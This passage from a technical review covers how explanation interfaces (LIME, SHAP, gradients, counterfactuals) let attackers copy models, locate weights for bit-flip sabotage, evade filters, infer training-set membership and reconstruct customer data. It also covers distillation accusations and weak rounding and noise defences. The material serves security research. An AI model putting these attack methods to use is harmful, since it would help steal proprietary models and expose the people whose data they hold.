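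In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison on six datasets and five kinds of model by replacing the features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest with randomly chosen ones. The rankings gave no systematic advantage over random choice.

LIME's bin edges raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points for continuous features. AUTOLYCUS treats these edges as decision boundaries, but by default they are quartiles of the background data and don't depend on the model. Magara and colleagues therefore let the attacker compute quartiles from the attacker's own data, which produced similar gains. Even quartiles of the few initial examples kept most of the benefit.

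They then built an attack, CUTPURSE, that requests no explanations. It uses the attacker's own bins, generates more varied inputs and searches for the boundary between inputs with different labels. On models with continuous features, its fidelity was 7.0 percentage points higher than that of AUTOLYCUS with LIME's edges and 16.3 points higher than that of AUTOLYCUS without them. The attacker needs class probabilities, knowledge of the type of model and some data similar to the target's.

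AUTOLYCUS uses only the order of the SHAP scores, not their values, so this result does not show that SHAP is harmless. If the scores explained the logit exactly, two explanations would reveal all 30 weights of the breast cancer model, whereas AUTOLYCUS needed 100 queries to make an imperfect copy.

The studies of gradient attacks have better comparisons. Milli and colleagues changed only whether the copy also learned from gradients or smoothed gradients. MEGEX used networks and training that closely matched its rerun of DFME, so the main difference was where the target's gradient came from.

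Attacks that use explanations should be compared with strong attacks that use only predictions, because a weaker baseline makes an explanation interface look more dangerous. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) estimates gradients from predictions by changing whole regions of an image instead of single pixels. A finite-difference gradient of a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries, but dividing the image into 50 regions would reduce this to 51.

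### Learning predictions and explanations together

Another group of attacks trains the copy to reproduce the target's explanations as well as its predictions. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes the general objective as a prediction loss combined with a distance between the two models' explanations. Milli and colleagues, for example, match gradients, but the explanations can also be importance maps or rankings.

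Yan and co-authors tested attacks that copy image classifiers, using four kinds of importance explanation. According to Oksuz and colleagues (2026), training on explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. They consider this one of the cleaner comparisons because the attacks with and without explanations share the same design. The gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST may be small because copies of such simple classifiers are already accurate without explanations.

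A later attack by Yan and co-authors needs no images and adds an explanation loss based on LIME or Grad-CAM, which highlight important regions of an image. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it outperformed DFME and another attack. Because this comparison is between different attacks, it does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to graph neural networks, which can classify molecules from their atoms and bonds. The target returns an importance score for each atom. Scores from different models or explanation methods can have very different scales, so the attack, EGSteal, trains the copy to put the atoms in the same order of importance as the target does. Training penalises the copy for each pair of atoms it ranks in the opposite order.

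EGSteal also uses explanations to create more training data without further queries. It removes some low-scoring atoms, or changes their bonds, and assumes that the target would still give the same answer. This assumption can fail, because removing several low-scoring atoms at once may change the answer.

Oksuz and colleagues (2026) report that, on one set of molecules, EGSteal increased fidelity by 11.59 percentage points over an attack that used only predictions. The gain varied with the type of network and explanation. It also combines the effects of matching the rankings and creating extra data, so it does not show how much matching the rankings contributed on its own.

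None of these joint-training attacks recovers the target's weights, however closely the copy's importance maps match.

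## What counterfactual explanations reveal about the decision boundary

Gradients and importance scores describe what influenced a decision. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a similar input that would have received a different decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $10,000 higher. The applicant learns what to change and can check whether the refusal depended on something it shouldn't have.

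The service looks for an input c that solves

minimise distance(x, c) subject to label(c) ≠ label(x)

The smallest change that flips a model's decision moves the input to the decision boundary, so each counterfactual explanation gives an attacker a point on or near that boundary.

The changes suggested by counterfactual explanations are not always practical. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) gives two suggestions for a 33-year-old whom a model had classified as earning at most $50,000. One was to get a doctorate, have $33,703 in capital gains and work one hour less a week.

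### One answer for a linear model

Suppose a bank approves a loan when f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 is zero or more. An applicant at (0, 0) scores −10, so the bank refuses. The nearest point on the boundary, by straight-line distance, is (1.2, 1.6), where 3·1.2 + 4·1.6 = 10. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the change from (0, 0) to (1.2, 1.6) points in the direction of the weights (3, 4). Its length, 2, is the applicant's distance from the boundary.

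The attacker can use (1.2, 1.6) as the weights. The bias must be −(1.2² + 1.6²) = −4 to make the score zero at the boundary point. These weights and bias are the bank's divided by 2.5, so they give the same decision for every applicant. One answer is enough for any number of features, whereas an attacker who sees only labels needs a separate binary search for each feature.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one counterfactual is enough to extract a linear model for any differentiable distance measure, such as straight-line distance. The result also covers logistic regression. These simple models are still common in banking, where regulators expect lenders to be able to explain their decisions.

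### Counterfactuals that change few features

Applicants usually prefer to change as few things as possible. A service can allow for this by minimising the sum of the absolute changes, known as the L1 distance. In the example, an applicant at (0, 0) can reach the boundary by raising x₁ alone by 3.33 or x₂ alone by 2.5. The second change is smaller, so the service returns (0, 2.5).

This answer shows that x₂ has the largest weight, which makes it the most influential feature if both features use comparable units. The attacker learns nothing about x₁ except that its weight is no larger in size than that of x₂.

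Counterfactuals for other applicants change the same feature, but comparing them reveals the remaining weights. For an applicant at (1, 0), the counterfactual is (1, 1.75). One extra unit of x₁ reduced the required x₂ by 0.75, so the first weight is 0.75 times the second.

Otto and colleagues prove that d + 1 counterfactuals are enough to extract a linear model with d features under this kind of distance, unless the first query lies exactly on the boundary. Extraction from numerical scores also takes d + 1 queries. Hiding the scores therefore does little to protect a linear model if the service returns exact counterfactuals, even sparse ones.

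An attacker can learn about the decision boundary even without choosing the queries. The answer (0, 2.5) means the bank would refuse every applicant whose differences from (0, 0) add up to less than 2.5, since otherwise the service would have returned a closer point. Otto and colleagues show how to use any collection of labels and counterfactuals to work out which other decisions are already certain.

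The proofs assume that the counterfactuals are exact and that every feature can take any value. Real applications include categorical features, such as type of employment, and features that applicants cannot change, such as age.

### Rebuilding trees and forests

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, which divides the input space into boxes with one decision each. A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, also divides the space into boxes. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, recover these boxes exactly. Their attack starts with the whole input space as one box:

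1. Query the point at the centre of the box.
2. Ask for a counterfactual inside the box.
3. If there is one, split the box at the new value of each feature that changed, and repeat the process on the parts.
4. If there is none, give the whole box the label of its centre.

In one example, the first query is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), which reveals a threshold of 0.4 on the second feature. A later query in the upper part reveals a threshold of 0.7 on the first feature.

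The counterfactual only needs to be locally optimal, meaning that no small adjustment would bring it closer to the query while keeping the different decision. But the service must let the attacker restrict the search to a box, and must report correctly when the box contains no counterfactual. The attacker then knows that every input in the box gets the same decision as the query, which is how they can be certain that the finished copy is functionally equivalent to the original model.

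If a tree has three thresholds on one feature and four on another, there are at most 4 × 5 = 20 boxes, and the attack takes at most 39 queries. Khouna and colleagues compare this with an attacker who already knows the tree and only has to confirm it. That attacker would need at least 8 queries. The worst case grows quickly with the number of features. A tree with three thresholds on each of ten features could take about 2 million queries.

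In tests on decision trees, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the exact attack of Tramèr and colleagues, which also requires the service to identify the part of the tree that made each decision. For random forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest because many of the trees overlap. However, the forest experiments used only the COMPAS data on criminal reoffending, which had five features.

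### Training a copy of a neural network

Neither of these exact results covers neural networks. Aïvodji and colleagues attacked small ReLU networks by training copies on the queries and their counterfactuals, using the target's labels for both. Each query therefore yields one example from each side of the boundary.

Their results on Adult, a set of census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, depended on what the attacker knew about the data. With 1,000 queries, the fidelity was:

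- 94% to 95% when the attacker had real records from the same source
- about 93% when the attacker knew how common each value of each feature was, but not which values occurred together
- 84% to 86% when the attacker knew neither and sent random inputs

Oksuz and colleagues (2026) cite the middle figure in their review. Knowing the target's architecture made little difference.

A copy trained on 8,059 labels without counterfactuals reached a fidelity of 81%, but this is a weak baseline. The copy predicted people's actual incomes with 76% accuracy, which is no better than always predicting $50,000 or less, since about 76% of the people in the dataset earn that much. The experiment shows that counterfactuals can produce a good copy, but it probably exaggerates their advantage over labels.

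### Seeing both sides of the boundary

Training a copy on both queries and counterfactuals can put its boundary in the wrong place. In the bank example, the service's boundary is at a distance of 2 from the applicant. If the service returns a counterfactual slightly past it, at 2.1, a copy trained on the applicant and this counterfactual will tend to put its boundary halfway between them, at about 1.05.

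*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) avoids this by also requesting the counterfactual of the counterfactual. The service returns a point back across the boundary, at a distance of 1.9. The midpoint of 1.9 and 2.1 is 2, the correct distance to the boundary. For a linear model, the pair of counterfactuals also gives the direction of the weights, so the attacker can calculate the whole model without training a copy.

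Wang and colleagues have no such proof for neural networks, and they train a copy on the pairs. They tested small networks on two artificial and three real datasets. With few queries, copies made by DualCF and by a variant that also trains on the original queries agreed with the target more often than copies made by earlier attacks, and their results varied less from run to run. The gap narrowed with more queries.

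DualCF needs counterfactuals for both approved and rejected applicants, but approved applicants rarely need to know what would get them rejected. So in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) designed an attack for services that explain only rejections. It trains the copy to give each counterfactual an approval probability of at least 0.5, with no penalty for higher values, so the copy's boundary can lie right beside the counterfactual.

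With 400 queries on four datasets, this achieved an average fidelity of 94% to 99% on test data, compared with 89% to 92% for the method of Aïvodji and colleagues.

### Tangent planes and polytopes

Dissanayake and Dutta also analyse how many counterfactuals an attacker needs. A ball growing around the query first touches the boundary at the closest counterfactual. If the boundary is smooth, the line from the query to that point is perpendicular to the boundary, so each exact answer reveals a tangent plane, a flat surface that matches the boundary at that point.

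If the approved region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it lies entirely on one side of every tangent plane. Together the planes enclose it in a polytope, a shape with flat faces, which fits more tightly as the attacker adds planes. For a smooth boundary and n random queries, the share of inputs on which the polytope and the target disagree shrinks in proportion to

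n^(−2/(d−1))

This rate is slow when there are many features. Halving the error takes 32 times as many queries with 11 features and 2,048 times as many with 23.

Neural networks rarely have convex approved regions, and the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces instead of a smooth curve. Flat pieces help the attacker, because one exact counterfactual on a piece determines all of it. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each. The probability of finding every piece with n random queries is then at least

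1 − k·(1 − v)ⁿ

where k is the number of cells that the boundary crosses. Each of these cells contains the counterfactuals of some share of all inputs, and v is the smallest such share. If the boundary crosses 1,000 cells, v can be at most 0.001, so even in the best case the formula requires about 11,500 queries for a 99% guarantee. An attacker does not know k or v in advance, and k can grow exponentially with the number of features.

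The analysis concerns the decision boundary and does not recover the network's weights. In principle, though, exact counterfactuals on both sides of a bend in the boundary would provide the two normal vectors that label-only attacks need, without long binary searches.

### Approximate and robust counterfactuals

The closest counterfactual remains difficult to compute exactly for complex models (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026, *Counterfactual Maps*), so services often return approximate ones. An approximate counterfactual may lie past the boundary or to one side of the closest point, in which case calculating a linear model's boundary from a single answer gives the wrong result.

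Trained copies are much less sensitive to such errors. DualCF worked about equally well when Wang and colleagues required counterfactuals to have an approval probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6. Networks often become confident only a short distance from the boundary, so even the 0.9 points were close to it. In tests on trees and forests, Khouna and colleagues found that copies trained on approximate counterfactuals were better than those trained on exact ones, probably because the approximate counterfactuals were more varied. They also report that their exact attack works with non-optimal counterfactuals.

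A robust counterfactual includes a safety margin so that the applicant is still approved after a small change in their circumstances. With a margin of 1 in the bank example, the service would return (1.8, 2.4) instead of (1.2, 1.6). The direction still matches that of the weights, and an attacker who knows the margin can subtract it.

Otto and colleagues calculate that robust counterfactuals double the number of queries, because the attacker must also request each input's label to know in which direction to subtract the margin. This offers little protection if the service already returns its decision with the explanation. An attacker who does not know the margin can use labels to search for the boundary along the line between the applicant and the counterfactual.

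Dissanayake and Dutta tested their attack with several kinds of counterfactual on a neural network trained on HELOC, a set of home-equity credit records. The table shows the copies' fidelity on test data.

| How the service chose the counterfactual | 100 queries | 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest straight-line distance | 95% | 96% |
| Smallest sum of changes | 95% | 96% |
| Some features fixed | 94% | 95% |
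| Nearest approved record | 95% | 96% |
| Robust to changes | 92% | 95% |
| Realistic, produced by a generative model | 80% | 82% |

Minimising the sum of changes made no difference here, although it greatly limits what one answer reveals about a linear model. Wang and colleagues, however, found that such counterfactuals helped DualCF less on real datasets when there were few queries. Only the generated counterfactuals reduced fidelity substantially. Many of them lie well inside the approved region, so they reveal less about the boundary but also require applicants to change more than necessary.

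### Several options per applicant

An applicant may be unable to follow a single suggestion, so some services return several. DiCE, a widely used program, chooses a set of counterfactuals that are close to the applicant's data but different from one another.

Each option gives an attacker another point near the boundary, and more varied options give points that are farther apart. If the bank offered the applicant at (0, 0) one option for changing each feature alone, it would return (0, 2.5) and (3.33, 0). Only one straight line passes through both points, so a single query would reveal the whole model. With d features, d such options would reveal the model if every feature has a nonzero weight.

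Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on neural networks by having the service return three, five or seven counterfactuals per query. The copies' fidelity on the Adult data rose with the number of counterfactuals. With five per query, it also tended to rise when they set DiCE to weight closeness and variety more heavily, which make the counterfactuals useful to applicants.

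## What an attacker gains from recovered parameters and features

Someone who has recovered a model's weights, or learned which features drive its decisions, might want to sabotage the model, craft inputs that evade it, learn about the people whose data it handles, or build a rival product. Researchers have demonstrated versions of all four in experiments. Only building a rival product has led to public accusations by companies and governments, and those accusations concern imitating models rather than recovering their weights.

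### Finding the weights that matter most

A parameter's sensitivity, written ∂f/∂θ, is the rate at which the output changes as the parameter changes. An attacker can compute it from a copy. Setting the parameter to zero is a change of −θ, so its estimated effect on the output is

−θ · ∂f/∂θ

Rescaling a neuron doesn't change this product, so ranking the weights by it gives the same order in a recovered copy as in the original. Ranking them by sensitivity alone may give a different order.

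The estimate is reliable only for small changes. At (4, 0), the two-neuron network from the earlier sections returns 4. The formula predicts that zeroing Q's weight on x₁ would raise the output by 12, and that zeroing P's would lower it by 8. Zeroing Q's weight switches Q off, so the output rises by only 6. Zeroing P's weight does lower the output by 8, so P's weight has the larger effect at this input. An attacker with a copy of the network can find the actual effect of a change by making it in the copy and running it.

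Some language models depend heavily on a handful of weights, called super weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu and co-authors found that removing a single weight from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters left it unable to write sensible text. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights reduced accuracy by at most a few percentage points. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* repeated the test on five models at the positions Yu and co-authors had published, and all five deteriorated severely. Zeroing the largest weights in two models had no effect, so size alone does not identify a super weight.

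An attacker who knows which weights matter must still interfere with the computer that runs the model to change them, for example by causing memory faults that flip stored bits. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), flipping 13 well-chosen bits out of 93 million reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1%. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the damage came from the choice of bits.

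Rakin and colleagues knew the exact weights. An attacker with a copy recovered through queries knows less, because the copy does not show the order in which the owner stores the neurons or the scale of their weights. The threat is even more remote for commercial language models, because Yu and co-authors found super weights in the feed-forward networks of early layers, while query attacks on these models have recovered only the output layer. Extraction adds nothing for open models, since anyone can already inspect their weights.

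### Getting past a filter

An attacker can try to get a message past a spam filter by repeatedly editing and resubmitting it, but each attempt uses a query and may attract attention. With a copy of the filter, the attacker can test the edits privately and send only the finished message.

A list of the most influential features helps an attacker even without a full copy of the model. Suppose a linear filter blocks a message when its score z is above zero. Changing only feature i, which has weight wᵢ, gets the message through once the change exceeds z/|wᵢ| in the direction that lowers the score, so the features with the largest weights in absolute value need the smallest changes. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured the benefit by adding words typical of legitimate mail to blocked spam. They needed up to 150 words to get half of the spam through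 without querying the filters, but 30 were enough when they could use test queries to choose the words.

The usual measure of an attack that uses a copy is its transfer rate, the share of inputs built to fool the copy that also fool the target. A functionally equivalent copy has a transfer rate of essentially 100% on inputs where the copy is accurate.

For fooling a model, a rough copy can be nearly as useful as the exact parameters. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trained copies of handwritten-digit classifiers hosted by three commercial services, then altered images to fool the copies. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84% of the altered images, Google's 89% and Amazon's 96%. The attacks on Google and Amazon used only 800 queries each.

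An attacker who only wants to evade a model therefore has little reason to compute its exact weights. In these tests, a perfect copy could have raised the transfer rate by at most 16 percentage points. But the classifiers were simple and undefended, and the researchers counted any wrong answer as a success. An exact copy may help more against a model that resists such attacks, or when the attacker needs a specific wrong answer.

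An attacker who has a counterfactual explanation may not even need to imitate the model, because the explanation is already an input that changes the decision. If a bank tells an applicant that $10,000 more income would have secured the loan, a dishonest applicant learns how much to overstate their income. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that counterfactuals found by following the model's gradient resemble the inputs attackers build to fool classifiers. Counterfactuals designed to look realistic are quite different from such inputs.

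### Identifying people in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The answer can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis.

Explanations can help an attacker identify training records because training tends to push the decision boundary away from those records, and a classifier's gradient is usually small far from the boundary. In a logistic regression model with weights 2 and −0.5, the gradient of the probability is (0.5, −0.125) on the boundary and about 25 times smaller where the probability is 0.99. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) used this to guess that a record was in the training data if the entries of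 its gradient varied little. Half of the records they tested were from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The test worked on shopping histories with 600 features and hospital stays with 6,170. The models for these datasets had overfitted, with accuracies of 100% and 98% on training records but only 75% and 52% on others. The test did no better than guessing on census records and data on diabetic patients, where the models had barely overfitted. It also failed on images, although those models had overfitted badly, because gradients differ too much from one image to the next.

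Shokri and colleagues also combined the gradient with the model's predictions and its error on each record, but the combination did no better than the best single source. So the gradient may add nothing if an attacker already sees class probabilities and knows the correct answer. The gradient is more useful when the interface returns only a label and an explanation.

Some explanations list the training records that most influenced a decision, which directly reveals that those records were in the training set. Shokri and colleagues used carefully chosen queries to reconstruct almost the entire training set when the data had many features. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so members of minorities were at particular risk.

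An attacker can use a counterfactual to infer whether a person's record was in the training data, by measuring the distance between the record and the suggested alternative. Pawelczyk and colleagues reasoned that this distance should be larger for training records, since training pushes the decision boundary away from them. In their stronger attack, the attacker trains models on similar data without the person's record, measures the distances those models give, and checks whether the target model's distance is unusual. This requires one counterfactual from the target model.

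The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. The table shows the stronger attack's results for three ways of finding counterfactuals.

| Data | Following the gradient | Random search | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.507 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 0.583 | 0.503 | 0.679 |
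| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.505 | 0.505 | None found |

Only one combination, HELOC with a generative model, leaked much about who was in the training data. The attack identified 5.13% of members when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of non-members. On a list of 1,000 people, 50 of them in the training data, it would correctly flag about three and wrongly flag about ten. The attack is more dangerous if the attacker already has reason to think many people on the list are members.

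This result also came from reversing the rule, because members were closer to their counterfactuals with the generative model, not farther away. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that such models tend to produce outputs that resemble their training records. An attacker would need to work out in advance which version of the rule applies. In the previous section, counterfactuals from a generative model gave the least help to someone copying a HELOC classifier. Using a generative model can therefore help protect a classifier from copying while exposing the people in the training data.

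Other systems may still be vulnerable despite the weak results elsewhere. All three datasets had fewer than 50 features. In tests on artificial data, the attack improved as the number of features grew, and with enough features it outperformed attacks based on the model's error.

An attacker may be able to learn whether a person's record was in the training data without querying the model. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals*, considered an attacker who only collects counterfactuals that a service has given to its customers. If these counterfactuals cluster around a person's record more closely than ordinary records do, that person was probably in the training data. Babaei and colleagues report that such attacks can succeed. One version of DiCE returns a real training record as the counterfactual, so the customer receives another person's data.

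Attacks on images have also improved. Oksuz and colleagues (2026) describe one by Liu and co-authors that alters the regions an explanation marks as important and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. On CIFAR-100, it reached an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 and identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. A version that chose regions without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement.

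### Reconstructing a customer's data

An explanation can also reveal the record it explains, even if that record was not in the training data. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, studied reports that list a customer's Shapley scores but leave out the customer's data. A company might send such reports to an outside firm that checks its model, or a customer might post one online, believing it harmless.

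For a linear model, recovered weights are enough to decode the report if the attacker also knows the average of each feature:

xᵢ = μᵢ + φᵢ/wᵢ

In the example from the section on gradient explanations, an attacker who knows the weights and averages can turn the scores 4, −1 and 2 back into the features 3, 4 and 1. Two explanations of the attacker's own inputs can supply both the weights and the averages, so the attacker can use knowledge of the model to recover personal data.

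Other models have no such formula, but an attacker can approximate one. Luo and colleagues first considered an attacker who has data similar to the customers'. The attacker submits this data, collects the Shapley scores and trains a second model to predict the features from the scores. They tested this on explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM, using six real datasets and four kinds of model. With 100 queries, the reconstructed features differed from the true ones by about 10% on average.

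An attacker without similar data can send random inputs and look for those whose scores match the customer's. This works for features whose scores change roughly linearly with their values. Luo and colleagues reconstructed at least 30% of the features this way, with an average deviation of about 14%.

The features that matter most to the model are generally the easiest to reconstruct. A feature that the model ignores gets a score of zero whatever its value, so the score reveals nothing about that value. Luo and colleagues argue that estimated Shapley values still contain some information despite sampling error, as long as this error varies less than the scores themselves.

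Leaving a sensitive feature out of the model may not protect it either. Oksuz and colleagues (2026) report that Duddu and Boutet inferred hidden attributes from explanations more accurately than from predictions alone. The inference still worked when the explanation omitted the sensitive feature, because other features correlate with it.

These attacks require someone else's report, which an attacker cannot get through queries alone. The attacker would have to find one that a customer had shared, or intercept or steal one. Companies and customers may guard such a report less carefully than the data behind it.

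### Copying a commercial model

To compete with another company's model, a company needs a model that does similar work, but it doesn't need the original's weights or a functionally equivalent copy. Distillation can help it build a similar model, with any architecture, through ordinary text access to the original.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts concentrated on Claude's strengths, such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot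 staff.

Liu and colleagues needed 300 million queries to recover most of a ReLU network with about 6,800 parameters. An attacker who distills a model gets far more from each query, because one long answer can contain a complete worked solution.

In September, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) made wider accusations in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI developers. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies and said that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Some details are inconsistent. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released it in late September 2025.

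OpenAI's models reason before they answer, and the company hides this reasoning from users. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from September, describes attackers who got the models to reproduce the reasoning as visible text. OpenAI said the attackers had not broken its encryption or entered its databases. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the company counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a core part of the activity but published no technical evidence for this.

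Moonshot had already rejected a related accusation in July, when the White House official Michael Kratsios said it had used Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. In *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, the Chinese journalist 李 (2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told reporters that K3's performance came from original changes to its architecture. 李 also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of K3, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

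Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that only 15 days separated Fable's July 1 release from K3's, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). That count leaves out some earlier access, because Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on June 9, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. China's government also rejected the accusation and said the country's AI industry had advanced independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Outside researchers complained of a lack of evidence (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

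These replies came before the September reports and address only part of the case. A model can have an original architecture and still be trained on another model's answers. Huang's and Xia's statements about K3 also don't settle whether Moonshot made the 3.4 million earlier exchanges that Anthropic described.

The accusations all concern using a model's outputs and reasoning as training data. In no publicly known incident has an attacker computed a company's weights from query answers. In the closest case, Carlini and colleagues extracted the output layers of two OpenAI models with the company's permission.

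## Defences against parameter recovery

Parameter recovery depends on precise answers to many unusual queries. A provider can therefore return less precise answers, train a network whose answers are harder to interpret, or detect and limit the queries. Most of these defences stopped at least one existing attack when researchers first tested them. Adaptive attacks are a harder test, because the attacker knows the defence and redesigns the attack to get around it. Returning only labels, for example, stopped the 2020 attack but not its successors, and OpenAI's change to the logit bias blocked only the cheapest attack on its models' output layers.

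### Rounding the answers

If two nearby inputs give the same output after rounding, the slope between them appears to be zero. In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, the output at (0.5, 0) is 3 and the slope along x₁ is 2. Raising x₁ by 0.0001 changes the output to 3.0002, but an interface that rounds to three decimals returns 3.000 for both inputs.

Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* (2026), a course report from MIT, tested output rounding against the attack of Carlini and colleagues. They rounded each output to the nearest multiple of s = 2^(1−N), where N is the number of bits. Without rounding, the attack succeeded in eight of nine trials. At 32 bits, where s is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, it failed in all nine. Rounding the weights to 16 bits instead did not stop the attack, because a network with rounded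 weights is still piecewise linear.

At 32 bits, rounding changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion on average, which few customers would notice. The change is larger than the rounding noise of 64-bit arithmetic, which has about 16 significant digits, although Noman and colleagues describe it as smaller.

The attacker can respond by moving the two inputs farther apart. Rounding moves each output by at most s/2, so if the inputs lie at a distance R on either side of a point, the measured slope is off by at most

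s / (2R)

If outputs are rounded to three decimals (s = 0.001), a slope estimated from inputs 0.01 apart can be off by 0.1. But the example network is linear from x₁ = −1 to x₁ = 2 on the line x₂ = 0, so the attacker can query at x₁ = −0.5 and x₁ = 1.5. These inputs are 2 apart (R = 1), so the estimated slope is off by at most 0.0005.

Noman and colleagues built an attack that finds a suitable R automatically. It quadruples R until the two outputs differ by at least 64 rounding steps, which keeps the error in the slope below about 1.6%. It also queries the midpoint. If that output is not roughly halfway between the other two, a neuron has switched between them, and the attack halves R. The attack then recovers the neurons' weights from the differences between neighbouring gradients, as the original attack does.

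The table shows how often each attack succeeded. A dash means that no figure was given.

| Bits | Rounding step s | Average change in outputs | Original attack | New attack, 20-10-1 | New attack, 40-20-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
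| 8 | 0.008 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The new attack counted as successful if the copy's average output error was below 50%, a loose standard. The best copies had errors of about 0.01% at 32 bits, and errors stayed below 10% at 20 bits. With coarser rounding, the attacker needs a wider R, but few linear regions are wide enough. More queries did not help. On an 80-40-1 network, the attack used 12.2 million queries at 18 bits and produced a copy with a 35% error, while at 8 bits it used 47.8 million queries and the error was 74%.

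Rounding to 8 bits may not prevent parameter recovery, although Noman and colleagues conclude that it is safe. In their test on a network with two hidden layers (10-15-15-1), the attack produced a copy with an error of only 11% at 8 bits. It failed only at 4 bits, where rounding changes the outputs by a few percent. This was a single trial, and all their networks were very small and trained on random data. How much rounding a network needs depends on the size of its linear regions, so a provider cannot assume that 8 bits will protect a different network.

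Wider steps between queries also overcame light rounding in Hasan and Vassilev's attack on smooth networks. Rounding is even less effective against distillation, which does not measure slopes. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding the target's probabilities lowered the accuracy of a copied CIFAR-10 classifier only from 80.8% to 80.3%.

### Adding noise

A provider can add a small random number to each answer. If the noise is independent for every query and averages zero, the attacker can repeat a query and take the mean. The errors partly cancel, so the mean of n answers has a typical error of

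σ / √n

where σ is the typical size of the noise. Reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many queries.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.001 and the attacker measures a slope from two inputs 0.01 apart. The typical error is √2 · 0.001 / 0.01, or about 0.14. Repeating both queries 10,000 times and averaging the results reduces it to 0.0014. For the 3-million-query attack on the 784-128-1 network, this would take 30 billion queries, or nearly ten years at 100 queries a second. But placing the inputs 1 apart reduces the error just as much without any repetition, provided that they stay in the same linear region. Noise is therefore most effective where those regions are small.

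Random rounding may reveal more than ordinary rounding to an attacker who can make enough queries. For example, an interface could round 3.0004 down to 3.000 in 60% of cases and up to 3.001 in the other 40%. A single answer then reveals little, but the mean of many answers approaches 3.0004, while ordinary rounding would return 3.000 every time.

To prevent attackers from averaging out the noise by repeating a query, the provider can fix the noise for each input, for example by computing it from the input and a secret key. However, the attacker can query n slightly different inputs within one linear region and fit a linear function to the answers. If each input has its own independent noise, the error again shrinks as 1/√n. The provider could give neighbouring inputs nearly the same noise, but that noise would mostly cancel when the attacker subtracted their outputs.

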